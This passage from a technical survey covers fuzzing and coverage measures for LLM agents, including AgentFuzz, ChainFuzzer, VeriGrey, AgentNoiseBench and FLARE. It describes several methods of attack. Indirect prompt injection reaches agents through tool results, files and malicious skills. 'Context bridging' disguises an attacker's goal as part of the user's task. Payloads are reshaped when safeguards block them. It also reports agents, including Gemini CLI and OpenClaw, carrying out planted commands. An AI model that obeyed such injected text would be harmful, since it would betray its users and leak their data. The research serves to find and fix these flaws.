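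With these weights, the rating can contribute five points, while the distance contributes at most half a point until the run reaches the sink. The search therefore depends mostly on the names of functions. A comparison with reduced versions supports this. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with the full score, 27 without the rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random.

One of AgentFuzz's two mutation operators rewords the request so that the agent picks the right tool. The other changes the request to meet conditions in the tool's code. For example, one agent's search tool ran part of the query as code only if the query contained a certain keyword. AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to work out such a keyword from the code, finds the part of the request that the agent passed to the tool, and inserts the keyword there.

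AgentFuzz identified 828 sinks in 20 open-source agents and tested each sink for up to five minutes. It found 34 vulnerabilities across 14 of the agents. Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34, and 23 have CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public register. LLMSmith, an earlier tool based on code analysis, found ten of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz's initial seed requests exposed 25 of the vulnerabilities without any mutation, so well-written seeds account for much of the result.

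To estimate how many vulnerable sinks AgentFuzz misses, the researchers reviewed 83 of the sinks it had not flagged and found one vulnerable. At that rate, it would have missed about ten vulnerable sinks in total, though one case is weak evidence. The missed sink was in Devika, an agent that stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only in a later exchange.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to find requests that exhaust an agent's memory or disk space. The attack depends on when the agent releases what it has used. Some agents free memory after each request, so a single request has to exhaust it. Others keep data until the chat session ends, or never delete it, so usage can build up over many requests. One agent limited the number of turns in a session and cut off slow downloads, but left every downloaded file on the disk after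 the session.

AgentDoS first determines from the code when the agent releases each resource. If the agent frees a resource after each request, AgentDoS scores the request by peak use during the run. Otherwise, it scores the request by the amount still in use afterwards. It also rates how close the request came to the intended operation, much as AgentFuzz does. AgentDoS reports a vulnerability when the agent's web service stops responding.

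AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents tested, and 15 of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers. AgentFuzz detected only 7.9% of the resource vulnerabilities in the same benchmark because its score doesn't reward heavy use of memory or disk. According to the public record for *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, only researchers who pass a review can get the prototype.

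### Tracing data through several tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but the agent ends up running whatever the web page's author wrote. The preprint *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such sequences in four stages.

To find sink tools, ChainFuzzer searches each tool's code for library calls on a list of those that run commands or code, send network requests, query databases or fill in templates. It then traces each call's arguments back through the code. A tool counts as a sink tool only if its input can influence one of those arguments, so a tool that always runs the same command does not count.

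ChainFuzzer works backwards from each sink tool, looking for tools that could supply its input. Two tools have a direct link if one returns something that the other accepts, such as a web address. They have an indirect link if one writes to a file or database and the other later reads or runs what is there. Indirect links matter because the text can sit in storage between the two steps, as it did in the Devika case that AgentFuzz missed. These rules also link tools that merely handle the same kind of data, such as a tool that summarises documents and one that creates a database index. Both handle text, but hardly any task would use one to feed the other, so a language model discards such chains. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that every link was correct in 183.

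To find a request that makes the agent follow the chain, ChainFuzzer has a language model write one that tells the agent, step by step, which tools to use. ChainFuzzer runs the request and records the trajectory. If the agent leaves the chain, another model call compares the trajectory with the intended sequence and identifies the cause: a file that didn't exist yet, a wrong argument, a wrong format, a wait for the user's approval, or a different choice of tool. ChainFuzzer then edits only the part of the request that caused the problem and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row. On the same 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27% of runs with the first drafts and in 95% with the repaired requests.

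**Confirming the effect.** ChainFuzzer plants a payload, which is text whose effect at the sink it can detect. If the first tool takes text from the user, ChainFuzzer puts the payload in the request. If the chain reads outside content, ChainFuzzer puts the payload in a tool's result or in a file or record that a tool will read. Where both are possible, it tests both. When the model's safeguards block a payload, ChainFuzzer changes the payload's form and tries again until it detects the effect or runs out of budget.

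The oracle depends on the sink. For a database, the payload has to reach the query and either visibly change the result or cause a telltale error. For a system command, the payload only has to influence the call's arguments.

Wu and colleagues applied ChainFuzzer to 20 open-source agent applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Tools examined | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
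| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a request that worked five times in a row | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that need more than one tool | 302 |

The vulnerabilities were in 19 of the 20 applications. The payload came from the user in 225 cases and from the environment in 140. Network requests were the only type of sink that the environment triggered more often than the user did (53 cases against 44), probably because agents often take web addresses from pages they read.

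The campaign took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, and found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens. AgentFuzz's figures work out to roughly 2.5 per million. The two studies share 13 applications but use different models and count different things, so the similarity is weak evidence of which tool is more efficient. Wu and colleagues compare ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself, which found 96 vulnerabilities when they couldn't repair requests and 132 when they couldn't change the payload.

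The requests name the tools and their order, and ChainFuzzer edits the requests until the agent complies. The total of 365 therefore counts cases where the agent *can* carry untrusted text to the sink, and doesn't measure how often an ordinary request, such as the one for a patch, would lead the agent there.

The 225 cases that start with the user also assume a malicious user steering an agent on someone else's server. OpenClaw, one of the 20 applications, can run on the user's own computer, where a user who can already run the same command gains nothing from such a flaw. The 140 cases that start in the environment are more worrying, because an honest user could be the victim. The preprint gives no CVE numbers or confirmations from developers, whereas outside bodies have at least registered most of AgentFuzz's findings.

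### Injecting faults into tool responses

In fault injection, the tester makes a working tool return a bad response on purpose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, derived five kinds of fault from logs of real use. Each has an equivalent in the log-cleaning task:

| Fault | Example with the listing tool |
| --- | --- |
| Execution failure | The first call returns a server error and the second one works |
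| Incomplete response | The list stops after four files, and a further call would return the rest |
| Erroneous output | The 12-day-old file appears as 120 days old, but its name contains the correct date |
| Misleading signal | The result includes a remark that nobody needs any of these files |
| Redundant information | Hundreds of lines about other folders surround the six files |

In every example the agent can still find the right answer, a condition that Wang and colleagues also impose.

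A language model, the generator *G*, produces the faults by rewriting tool results, and can rewrite user messages in a similar way. The researchers tuned its instructions, *θ*, to do as much damage as possible to one reference agent, based on OpenAI's o3:

*θ\** = arg max *L*(*A*ref, *G*(*x*; *θ*)), provided that the task remains solvable

Here *x* is the original tool result or user message, and *L* measures how much worse the reference agent *A*ref performs. After this step, the instructions were frozen and used to test 24 models.

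On τ²-Bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, tool faults lowered every model's score. Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning scored highest without faults but fell from 0.87 to 0.56. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61, which was the highest score with faults. The smallest drop was o3's, from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the researchers had tuned the faults against it. Disturbed user messages lowered scores less than tool faults did on this benchmark. On VitaBench, a second set of interactive tasks, the two kinds of disturbance often lowered scores by about the same amount, and GPT-5.2 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either.

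Freezing the generator makes the comparison fair because every model faces the same conditions. It also prevents the tested agent's behavior from influencing the next fault, which is the main difference from feedback-guided fuzzing. If the log-cleaning agent handles server errors well but deletes the wrong files when the list is incomplete, the frozen generator cannot concentrate on incomplete lists. A feedback-guided fuzzer could treat the unusual run as new, for instance because of its sequence of tool calls, and then cut the list at other points.

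A drop in score is also harder to interpret than a payload at a sink, and *SSCBench* (2026) focuses on whether fault-injection tests are valid evidence. Faulty documentation can make the drop even harder to interpret. *PALADIN* (2025), which covers how agents recover from tool failures at runtime, assumes that the documentation is correct and recommends tools such as ToolFuzz to check it beforehand.

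### Changing the request or the environment

All five systems test how agents use tools, but most do not change the tools or their data. The table compares what each system changes between tests and which results influence the next test.

| System | What it alters | What guides the next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToolFuzz | A tool's arguments in isolation, then the request | Errors from the isolated tool |
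| AgentFuzz | The request | How close the run came to the sink |
| AgentDoS | The request, which may point to a few prepared files | Closeness to the sink, and use of memory or disk |
| ChainFuzzer | The request, and for some chains a tool's result, a file or a record | Where the agent left the chain, and whether the payload took effect |
| AgentNoiseBench | Tool results or user messages | Nothing from the agent under test |

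AgentFuzz and AgentDoS record in detail what a request does inside the agent's code, but they don't alter the environment to see how the agent responds. The prepared files in AgentDoS stay the same throughout a campaign, and whether the agent opens them depends only on the request. AgentNoiseBench alters the environment, but without using feedback from the agent it is testing.

Only ChainFuzzer does both, and only to get a payload to a sink it has already chosen. It puts the payload in a file or a tool's result. With the log-cleaning agent, it could find that a file name ends up in a system command. Removing the ages from the listing would be no use to ChainFuzzer, because an agent that then guesses and deletes the wrong logs never sends a payload to a sink.

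## Coverage from tool calls and workflow structure

A fuzzer without a particular target sink needs another way to tell whether a run did something new. Branch coverage of the agent's program works poorly because it barely reflects the model's choices. *VeriGrey* gives the example of a coding agent with one tool for reading files and another for writing them. The agent's program runs the same code for both calls, although only the write call can overwrite the file.

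### What branch coverage still shows

The program around the model, called the harness, parses the model's replies, passes on tool calls and determines what happens after an error. It has bugs of its own. In the preprint *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly the developers of ten popular open-source agents test this code, concentrating on the parts that depend on the model's output. To find these parts, they traced the output of every model call through assignments, function calls and message objects. On average, these parts make up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, because they contain the code that selects how to handle each reply.

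The developers' tests ran an average of 44.3% of these lines and 41.2% of these branches. Line coverage ranged from 5.4% for RD-Agent to 92.8% for Kimi Code, whose developers have built reusable helpers that imitate valid model replies and tool servers. Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the code, and on average the tests caught only 33.6% of them. About another quarter of the faults went undetected even though a test ran the code containing them.

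The researchers then sampled 700 of the conditions at which this code branches. Tests had exercised every outcome of about a quarter of the conditions, and had never reached half of them. The gaps were uneven:

| What the condition governs | Conditions fully covered |
| --- | --- |
| Handling the tool calls that the model proposes | 63 of 165 (38%) |
| Handling what the tools return | 16 of 87 (18%) |
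| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Deciding which agent or step comes next | 14 of 98 (14%) |

In a separate classification by the kind of check a condition makes, policy guards did best, with 15 of 30 fully covered. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a declared format, so a developer can write valid examples. Recovery and coordination depend on what happened earlier in the run, which is harder to reproduce by hand.

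An altered environment can produce that history without anyone writing it. If the log cleaner's listing tool returns an error, the run enters the recovery code and a branch counter records it. Branch coverage is therefore worth collecting as a check on the harness, and tests aimed at uncovered branches find bugs. HarnessTester, the researchers' test generator, found 122 bugs in current versions of the ten agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. Neither branch coverage nor these tests show whether a real model would delete the right logs.

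### Tool calls as the signal

*VeriGrey* looks for indirect prompt injections and measures coverage by the sequence of tool calls instead of by branches. To record the sequence, the tester adds a wrapper at each point where the agent's code invokes a tool. The wrapper appends the tool's name and arguments to the record of the run, runs the tool as usual and returns its result. In Python this takes one extra line at each point, and many agent frameworks already mark those points.

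A campaign starts with one user task and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending a secret file to an outside address. VeriGrey makes one seed per goal from a standard injection template. It runs the user task with each seed's text planted in something the agent reads, and stores the resulting tool sequences. Every later mutant then has one of three fates:

- If the agent carries out the attacker's goal, VeriGrey saves the run as a vulnerability.
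- If the attack fails but the tool sequence is new, the mutant joins the corpus.
- If the attack fails and the sequence is familiar, VeriGrey discards the mutant.

Unlike GPTFuzzer, VeriGrey can therefore build on a failed attack that changed what the agent did.

A seed's *energy* is the number of mutants that a fuzzer makes from it. VeriGrey sets this number by giving the seed one point each for a tool that no earlier run had called, a new transition from one tool to the next, and a new sequence of tools. A new tool nearly always brings a new transition and a new sequence, so a seed whose run calls a new tool nearly always gets three mutants. A seed whose run only arranges familiar transitions in a new order gets one.

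This rule can favour the wrong seed. Suppose the log cleaner has so far listed the folder and deleted three files. In one mutant, it deletes five. In another, it reads a file before deleting the right three. The second run gets three points for using a new tool and the first gets only one, even though something went wrong in the first.

A language model writes the mutants. It receives the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the text that failed and the tool sequence it produced. *VeriGrey* uses a method called *context bridging*, in which the new text presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task, because models trained to resist injections tend to notice orders unrelated to their work. The tool sequence helps the writing model work out why the text failed. If the agent carried on with the user's task, the link to that task was too weak. If it started towards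 the attacker's goal and got stuck, the text needs clearer steps.

So the fuzzer uses the sequence both to select seeds and to guide their mutation. Without the sequence, the share of the attacker's goals reached on AgentDojo fell from 70.7% to 59.6%.

### Vulnerabilities in Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

*VeriGrey* also reports tests on two widely used agents. In the test of Gemini CLI, running on Gemini 2.5 models, the user asked the agent to fix a real bug in the web framework Django and then run a security scan. The scanning tool belonged to the attacker. The researchers wrote ten attack goals, five of them harder because they involved files or settings outside the project folder, and allowed 50 runs for each group of five. VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals, including four of the harder ones.

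VeriGrey reached three of the hard goals because Gemini CLI restricts many of its tools to the project folder but lets its command-line tool reach the rest of the machine. For one of these goals, the agent twice accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. It tried a different command each time until one worked. The goal that VeriGrey never reached required the agent to install a program first, which the goal's description didn't mention. The researchers had allowed all of Gemini CLI's actions in advance, so no user could refuse a suspicious command.

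VeriGrey tested OpenClaw with ten skills from a set of 74 that security scanners had flagged in OpenClaw's public registry. Each was chosen because its harm would be visible in a trajectory. In their original form, only one of the ten led OpenClaw to do harm, whichever of three models it used. VeriGrey then had up to 20 runs per skill to find a variant that worked. It succeeded with all ten on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. Some variants presented the harmful step as routine set-up, and others added an invented example of use. In one case, OpenClaw recognised the skill's description as a likely attack but still ran the attacker's command.

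These counts show that the agents can fail this way. They don't give a rate for malicious skills in general, because the researchers selected the ten. They also don't show how much coverage helped on OpenClaw, where a good rewrite and 20 attempts might have been enough without feedback from tool sequences.

### How much of an agent a set of tests has covered

VeriGrey uses coverage to pick its next test, but a developer with a finished set of tests needs to know whether it is thorough enough to stop. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), the last of whom also co-wrote *VeriGrey*, write that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". Developers instead rely on project-specific judgements, such as a list of edge cases, a sample of trajectories, or an acceptable failure rate, which makes it hard to compare testing across projects.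 Huo and colleagues want measures that count patterns of tool use, handoffs between agents, memory states and effects on the environment, and that account for random variation.

*AgentAssay*, which is mainly about statistical tests for repeated runs, proposes five measures, each between 0 and 1:

*C* = (*C*tool, *C*path, *C*state, *C*boundary, *C*model)

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| *C*tool | Tools that the agent called ÷ tools it has |
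| *C*path | Distinct decision paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
| *C*state | 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of distinct simplified states seen and λ the number expected for this kind of agent |
| *C*boundary | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ extreme values identified |
| *C*model | Models tested ÷ models that the agent is meant to support |

A *decision path* is the order of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay uses a formula from ecology that estimates the number of species from a sample. If the tests have produced *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

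The log-cleaning agent shows how the first two measures work. Suppose it has four tools: one lists the folder, one reads a file, one deletes a file, and one changes the retention setting. The six files and the 30-day limit are the same as before. Here are five invented runs:

| Run | Tool calls | Ages of deleted files | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The original case | List, delete × 3 | 45, 70, 90 | No |
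| 2. Reworded request | List, delete × 3 | 3, 12, 29 | Yes |
| 3. Retention setting missing | List, then ask the user | None | No |
| 4. Ages missing from the listing | List, read × 6, delete × 3 | 45, 70, 90 | No |
| 5. File name that reads as an order | List, delete × 6 | All six | Yes |

The agent has called three of its four tools, so *C*tool = 3/4, or 75%. Runs 1 and 2 share a tool sequence, so there are four distinct sequences. Run 1 is correct, but run 2 deletes exactly the logs that the company wanted to keep. An oracle that examines the folder can still catch run 2. But a fuzzer that compares tool names won't add run 2 to the corpus, so it will never try variations on the request that caused the mistake.

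If each run is assumed to end with one reply to the user, the paths counted in *C*path differ only where the tool sequences do. Three paths occurred once and one occurred twice, so the estimated total is 4 + 9/2 = 8.5, and *C*path = 4/8.5, or 47%. If a sixth run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 13 and coverage falls to 38%. If it repeats run 3 instead, coverage rises to 80%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that path coverage can drop after a discovery and argues that the effect vanishes as the sample grows. But the figure is nearly meaningless with six runs, and agent runs are expensive enough that small samples will be common.

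The other measures depend on choices the tester makes beforehand. A campaign that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores 63% on *C*state, and a tester who expects fewer states will report a higher score for the same runs. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so a zero in one makes the total zero. A low score reduces the total less severely. A team that tests one of five supported models and scores perfectly on everything else gets 72%.

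AgentAssay can also use the scores to choose new tests. It finds the measure furthest below its target and generates a test to raise it, such as a request meant to trigger an unused tool. The new test changes the request, or the model if the measure is *C*model, but not the environment.

*AgentAssay* also proposes that a test set with higher coverage on every measure will find at least as many faults on average, under certain conditions on how the faults are distributed. Those conditions matter because runs 1 and 2 have the same tool and path coverage, but only run 2 exposes a fault.

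Aiming for full tool coverage is also a problem. An agent asked to delete old logs should not change the retention setting, so reaching 100% would take either a different request or an agent that oversteps its task. *C*tool counts both the same way.

### Coverage over a graph of agents

When several agents share the work, developers often declare which agent may use which tool and which agents may hand work to one another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, a preprint, turn these declarations into a graph. Its nodes are agents and tools, and its edges are permissions, restrictions and handoffs. They define four criteria:

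- *Agent coverage*: every agent that the workflow can reach takes part in at least one test.
- *Allowed-tool coverage*: every agent uses every tool it is allowed to use.
- *Restricted-tool coverage*: for every tool that an agent must not use, some test produces explicit evidence that the restriction came into play.
- *Delegation coverage*: every declared handoff takes place.

Each item to be covered is an *obligation*. Coverage for each criterion is the fraction of its obligations that at least one test has met. An airline's customer-service workflow has three agents, two permissions, four restrictions and four handoffs, for a total of 13 obligations.

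The restricted-tool criterion requires explicit evidence, such as a refusal, a block or an attempted call, because the absence of a call proves very little. If a passenger asks the question-answering agent about baggage, the agent has no reason to change a seat, so the test doesn't show whether it would obey the ban on changing seats.

To meet an obligation, a language model writes a user request that should produce the required behaviour without naming the tool or agent. The system runs the request and checks the trajectory. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the system gives the language model a record of what happened and has it try again, up to five times. In one workflow, an agent was supposed to hand Spanish speakers to another agent. It answered the first three requests itself and made the handoff only on the fourth.

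Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten workflows, with 403 obligations in total, once each, using GPT-4.1-mini and simulated tools. The tests covered 45 of 65 permissions and 31 of 41 handoffs. (The preprint's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but those figures don't fit the total of 403.) Agents were harder to reach when they were two or more handoffs from the start, or when their roles overlapped with another agent's. One workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 missed permissions, many of them missed because the test system could not call certain handoffs that the graph listed as tools.

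For the 248 restrictions, the requests were meant to get an agent to do something forbidden, and in 23 cases it tried. The experiment counts only attempted calls, although the definition also includes refusals. A workflow would therefore score zero if its agents refused every forbidden request, or if its tests gave them no reason to attempt a forbidden call. The airline workflow scored 0 out of 4. In one of its tests, an agent other than the intended one attempted a forbidden call, which at least shows that the recording worked.

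Covering a permission doesn't show that the agent used the tool well either. In a further test, the simulated tools returned garbled data. The agent sometimes turned this data into a plausible answer, and the test passed because it checked only that the agent had called the tool, finished, and not repeated a raw error message. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that full coverage doesn't guarantee safety or correctness.

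These tests vary the request and, in the garbled-data test, one tool's response, but the graph could also guide changes to the environment. Suppose one agent lists the logs and another deletes them, and the first is not allowed to delete anything. A hostile file name would reach the first agent through the listing. If that agent then tried to delete a file, the mutant would cover a restriction that ordinary user requests might never test.

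### How much detail a signature should keep

Runs 1 and 2 of the log cleaner have the same signature because a sequence of names doesn't record which files the agent deleted. Adding detail to the signature separates the two runs, but too much detail also separates runs that do the same work.

| Signature | Distinct signatures in the five runs | Separates runs 1 and 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set of tools called | 3 | No |
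| Sequence of tool names | 4 | No |
| Sequence of names, plus whether each deleted file is past the limit | 5 | Yes |
| Sequence of names with full arguments | 5 | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows appears when the agent repeats a task. It can delete the same three old logs in six orders. With full arguments, each order produces a new signature, although the folder ends up the same every time. Run 4, which reads six files before deleting three, has 720 × 6 = 4,320 possible orders. Arguments that contain free text, such as search queries or emails, are worse, because a model rarely words them the same way twice. Once nearly every run counts as new, the fuzzer keeps nearly every mutant, and coverage no longer guides the search.

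*VeriGrey* doesn't make clear where it falls on this scale. Its wrapper records both tool names and arguments, but its description of how runs are compared mentions only tools and their order. The difference would matter for Gemini CLI, where the agent tried several commands before one achieved the attacker's goal. If only names count, those attempts are repeated calls to the same command-line tool, and the fuzzer can't distinguish which came closer to the goal. Counting full arguments would make every attempt new, but it would do the same for almost any other run, so most seeds would get all three points of energy.

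Tool names probably work best when each tool does one narrow job, as in AgentDojo, where sending an email and making a payment are separate tools. A coding agent that works mostly through a command line may call the same tool repeatedly to do very different things. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence that sequences of tool names would guide a search well on such an agent.

AFL handles a similar problem with loops by grouping counts into coarse ranges. Doing the same would help with a folder of 60 logs, where every possible number of deletions gives a new exact sequence. But AFL's ranges also put five and six deletions together, and they don't separate runs 1 and 2, which both delete three files.

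The third row of the table avoids both problems by keeping only one fact about each deleted file. The tester has to choose that fact, and here it comes from the company's retention rule. Even if an audit needs the 90-day-old log, a run that deletes it will have the same signature as run 1. The delete call contains only a file name, so to compute the signature, the fuzzer also has to look up the file's age and the retention limit in the environment state.

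## Coverage from behaviours and environment states

A signature can separate the log cleaner's first two runs only if it records what the deletions meant or what state they left the environment in. A fuzzer can get this information by having a language model interpret the run's log or by inspecting the environment afterwards. Either way, someone first has to decide which behaviours or states to count.

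### A list of expected behaviours

FLARE, a fuzzer for multi-agent applications, uses a language model to write a specification, which later serves as the oracle, and two lists for measuring coverage. The model is given the application's source code, including each agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the settings that control which agent speaks when. It is also given the rules of AutoGen, the framework the application is built on.

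The first list breaks each agent's job into small tasks. If an agent has two choices in the same situation, each choice is a separate task. FLARE then adds three kinds of misbehaviour: an agent produces no valid output for three turns in a row, keeps going after the work is finished, or drifts away from its job.

The second list contains every order in which the agents may take their turns. Hui and colleagues use the example of ShortsMaker, in which a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director produce a short video. The list has one entry if the developers fix the order, and two if the agents can choose, because the voice actor and the designer can go in either order once the script is ready.

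After each run, a language model reads the full log and matches what each agent did to the tasks and misbehaviours on the first list. FLARE also compares the order of turns with the second list. If nothing matches, it merges consecutive turns by the same agent, folds nested tool calls into the turn that made them, lets independent steps swap places, and compares again. A model does this matching too. The two measures are

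*C*intra = behaviours seen in at least one run ÷ behaviours on the first list

*C*inter = paths seen in at least one run ÷ paths on the second list

FLARE raises the weights of the seed and the kind of change by a fixed step if either measure rises, and lowers them by a fixed step if neither does. Upper and lower limits on the weights keep any seed from dominating the selection or dropping out of it.

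A list like this could separate the log cleaner's runs 1 and 2. The log shows the age of every file, so a model could match run 1 to "deletes logs past the limit" and run 2 to "drifts away from its job".

### What FLARE covered and found

Hui and colleagues used FLARE to test 16 small open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code each. On average, it covered 96.9% of the paths and 91.4% of the behaviours. It covered every path in 15 applications and every ordinary task in all 16, so the uncovered behaviours were all misbehaviours. An application whose agents never misbehaved could not reach 100% behaviour coverage.

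The lists also fill up quickly when an application is this small. Once only misbehaviours are left to cover, FLARE rewards a run only if an agent goes wrong in one of the three listed ways. Every other run lowers a seed's weight. If this continues, all the seeds reach the lower limit and FLARE picks among them at random.

FLARE reported 61 failures:

| Type of failure | Number | Most frequent cause |
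| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent does its task wrongly | 25 | It departs from its instructions (15) |
| A tool call is missing, wrong or fails | 16 | The application can't recover from a tool error (7) |
| The run ends too early or doesn't end properly | 11 | The run exceeds its limit on rounds (6) |
| Agents act in the wrong order | 4 | An agent speaks before the agent it depends on (4) |
| The program crashes | 5 | |

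In one case, an agent was instructed to analyse property listings in Rome but processed data for Milan. A sequence of tool names would not reveal that mistake. In ShortsMaker, the director agent made the video but could not end the run, because the settings didn't allow any agent to speak twice in a row.

### When the mapping model makes a mistake

The mapping model can miss a behaviour that occurred or report one that didn't, and a false report has the more lasting effect. After a miss, FLARE may lower a weight that it should have raised, but it can still record the behaviour in a later run. After a false report, the behaviour stays recorded as covered, so FLARE will not reward the first run in which it actually occurs.

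Even a low error rate matters over a long campaign. Suppose no agent ever performs a particular behaviour, but the model wrongly reports it in 1% of runs, independently each time. After 100 runs, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that FLARE has marked it as covered.

Hui and colleagues checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of their 64 parts correct, but they report no similar check of the mapping. They also repeated the experiment with Gemini-3-Pro instead of GPT-4.1 as FLARE's own model. Behaviour coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6% and path coverage from 96.9% to 90.6%, but branch coverage rose from 81.7% to 84.7% and the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67.

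The second set of runs may have been less varied, despite the higher branch coverage. But Gemini may also have produced longer lists or read the logs more strictly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because the same model did both jobs. A tester comparing two coverage figures should therefore use the same list and the same mapping model for both.

### Counting the changes that the tester made

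U-Fuzz, the fuzzer for agent memory, has a measure that doesn't depend on interpreting a log. It counts the changes that the fuzzer has tried. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* defines a *mutation obligation* as

*ω* = (*x*, *o*, *u*)

where *x* is a seed, *o* is a mutation operator and *u* is the target, meaning the particular part of the query or memory that the operator would change. At the start of round *r*, U-Fuzz lists all the obligations that apply to its current seeds. Coverage is then

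Cov(*r*) = obligations with at least one valid mutant that U-Fuzz has run ÷ all obligations on the list

Suppose the only seed asks where Emma lives, and the memory also contains Bob's and Carol's homes. Asking about Bob or Carol instead gives two obligations, updating Emma's home gives a third, and deleting it gives a fourth. If those are the only operators in use, four valid mutants bring coverage to 100%, even if the agent answers "Chicago" every time. Coverage here measures only whether the tester has made every planned change, regardless of how the agent responds.

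U-Fuzz tries every uncovered obligation before it makes extra variants of those already covered. It is certain to cover them all if the budget allows one run per obligation and each obligation yields a valid mutant within a set number of attempts. The mutants it keeps create new obligations, so the next round starts with a new list. The lists include only kinds of change for which someone has written an operator.

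A second measure in the same preprint is the share of stored memories that the agent has retrieved at least once. This depends on what the memory system does, but it still misses a lot. In the experiments on the LoCoMo conversations, the researchers compared U-Fuzz with a version that kept a mutant only if it brought up a memory that no earlier run had retrieved:

| Memory system | Search | Memories retrieved | Distinct failures |
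| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphiti | New memories only | 47% | 30.3 |
| Graphiti | U-Fuzz | 46% | 62.0 |
| A-Mem | New memories only | 54% | 31.3 |
| A-Mem | U-Fuzz | 55% | 73.3 |

The two searches reached about the same share of memories, but U-Fuzz found at least twice as many failures. A memory counts as covered the first time the agent retrieves it, although the agent may find Emma's address with one wording and miss it with another. U-Fuzz also keeps mutants that make the agent retrieve a new combination of memories, so it continues testing memories it has already reached.

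### Varied inputs and varied behaviour

A fuzzer can also produce very different inputs that all lead to much the same behaviour. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of inputs and the variety of behaviours separately in their preprint *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested controllers, not language models. The controllers had learned by trial and error to drive a car or keep a robot upright in a simulator, and a fuzzer altered the starting conditions, such as the terrain.

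The researchers gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each and repeated every campaign five times. They then sorted the starting conditions that led to crashes into clusters of similar cases, and did the same with the agent's movements in those runs. These are the averages for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot:

| Method | Distinct crashes | Clusters of starting conditions | Clusters of behaviour |
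| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 |

SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting conditions, but its crashes fell into only two clusters of behaviour. QDFuzz, which explicitly searches for different behaviours, found the most of them, though random testing found almost as many.

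These numbers are rough. SeqDivFuzz's figure of 8.0 varied widely between repetitions, and it had only 97 crashes to group. The score that Kang and colleagues used to choose the number of clusters requires at least two, so a result of 2.0 may just mean that no clear groups emerged. Varied inputs sometimes go with varied behaviour, but a tester can't assume they will. In CARLA, a driving simulator, CureFuzz had the most clusters of starting conditions (12.0) and a fairly high number of behaviour clusters (7.4), while G-Model had the most behaviour clusters (10.4) with only 2.0 clusters of starting conditions.

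The same could happen when a fuzzer alters files and records. It might build hundreds of different log folders while the agent does the same few things in all of them. Obligation coverage would not detect this, because it counts only the fuzzer's changes.

### States of the environment

In the workshop paper *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the states that a program reaches. Their fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, is built from LLM agents, but in the case study it tests an ordinary chess program rather than an LLM agent. The program comes from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

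One model reads the program's source code, and a second chooses which variables describe the program's state. A third adds lines to the code that print those variables. ASA-Fuzz can record a variable's latest value, its running total or the set of values it has had. It can also record whether a condition holds or how often it has held. For the chess program, the second model chose the whole board, written as a string of 64 characters. ASA-Fuzz keeps a mutant only if it produces a state that no earlier run has reached.

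Another model writes the mutation operators as ordinary code. One operator finds a knight on the board and adds a legal knight's move to the input. The models used about 1.2 million input tokens for this preparation, and the fuzzer could then run the program without calling a model for each test.

In two hours, ASA-Fuzz reached more than 100,000 different boards, 929 times as many as AFL++. Its median test made about 25 moves that changed the board, compared with 3 for AFL++. Yet AFL++ covered slightly more edges in the code, about 470 compared with about 450 for ASA-Fuzz. Yin and colleagues think AFL++ mostly explored the code that rejects bad input.

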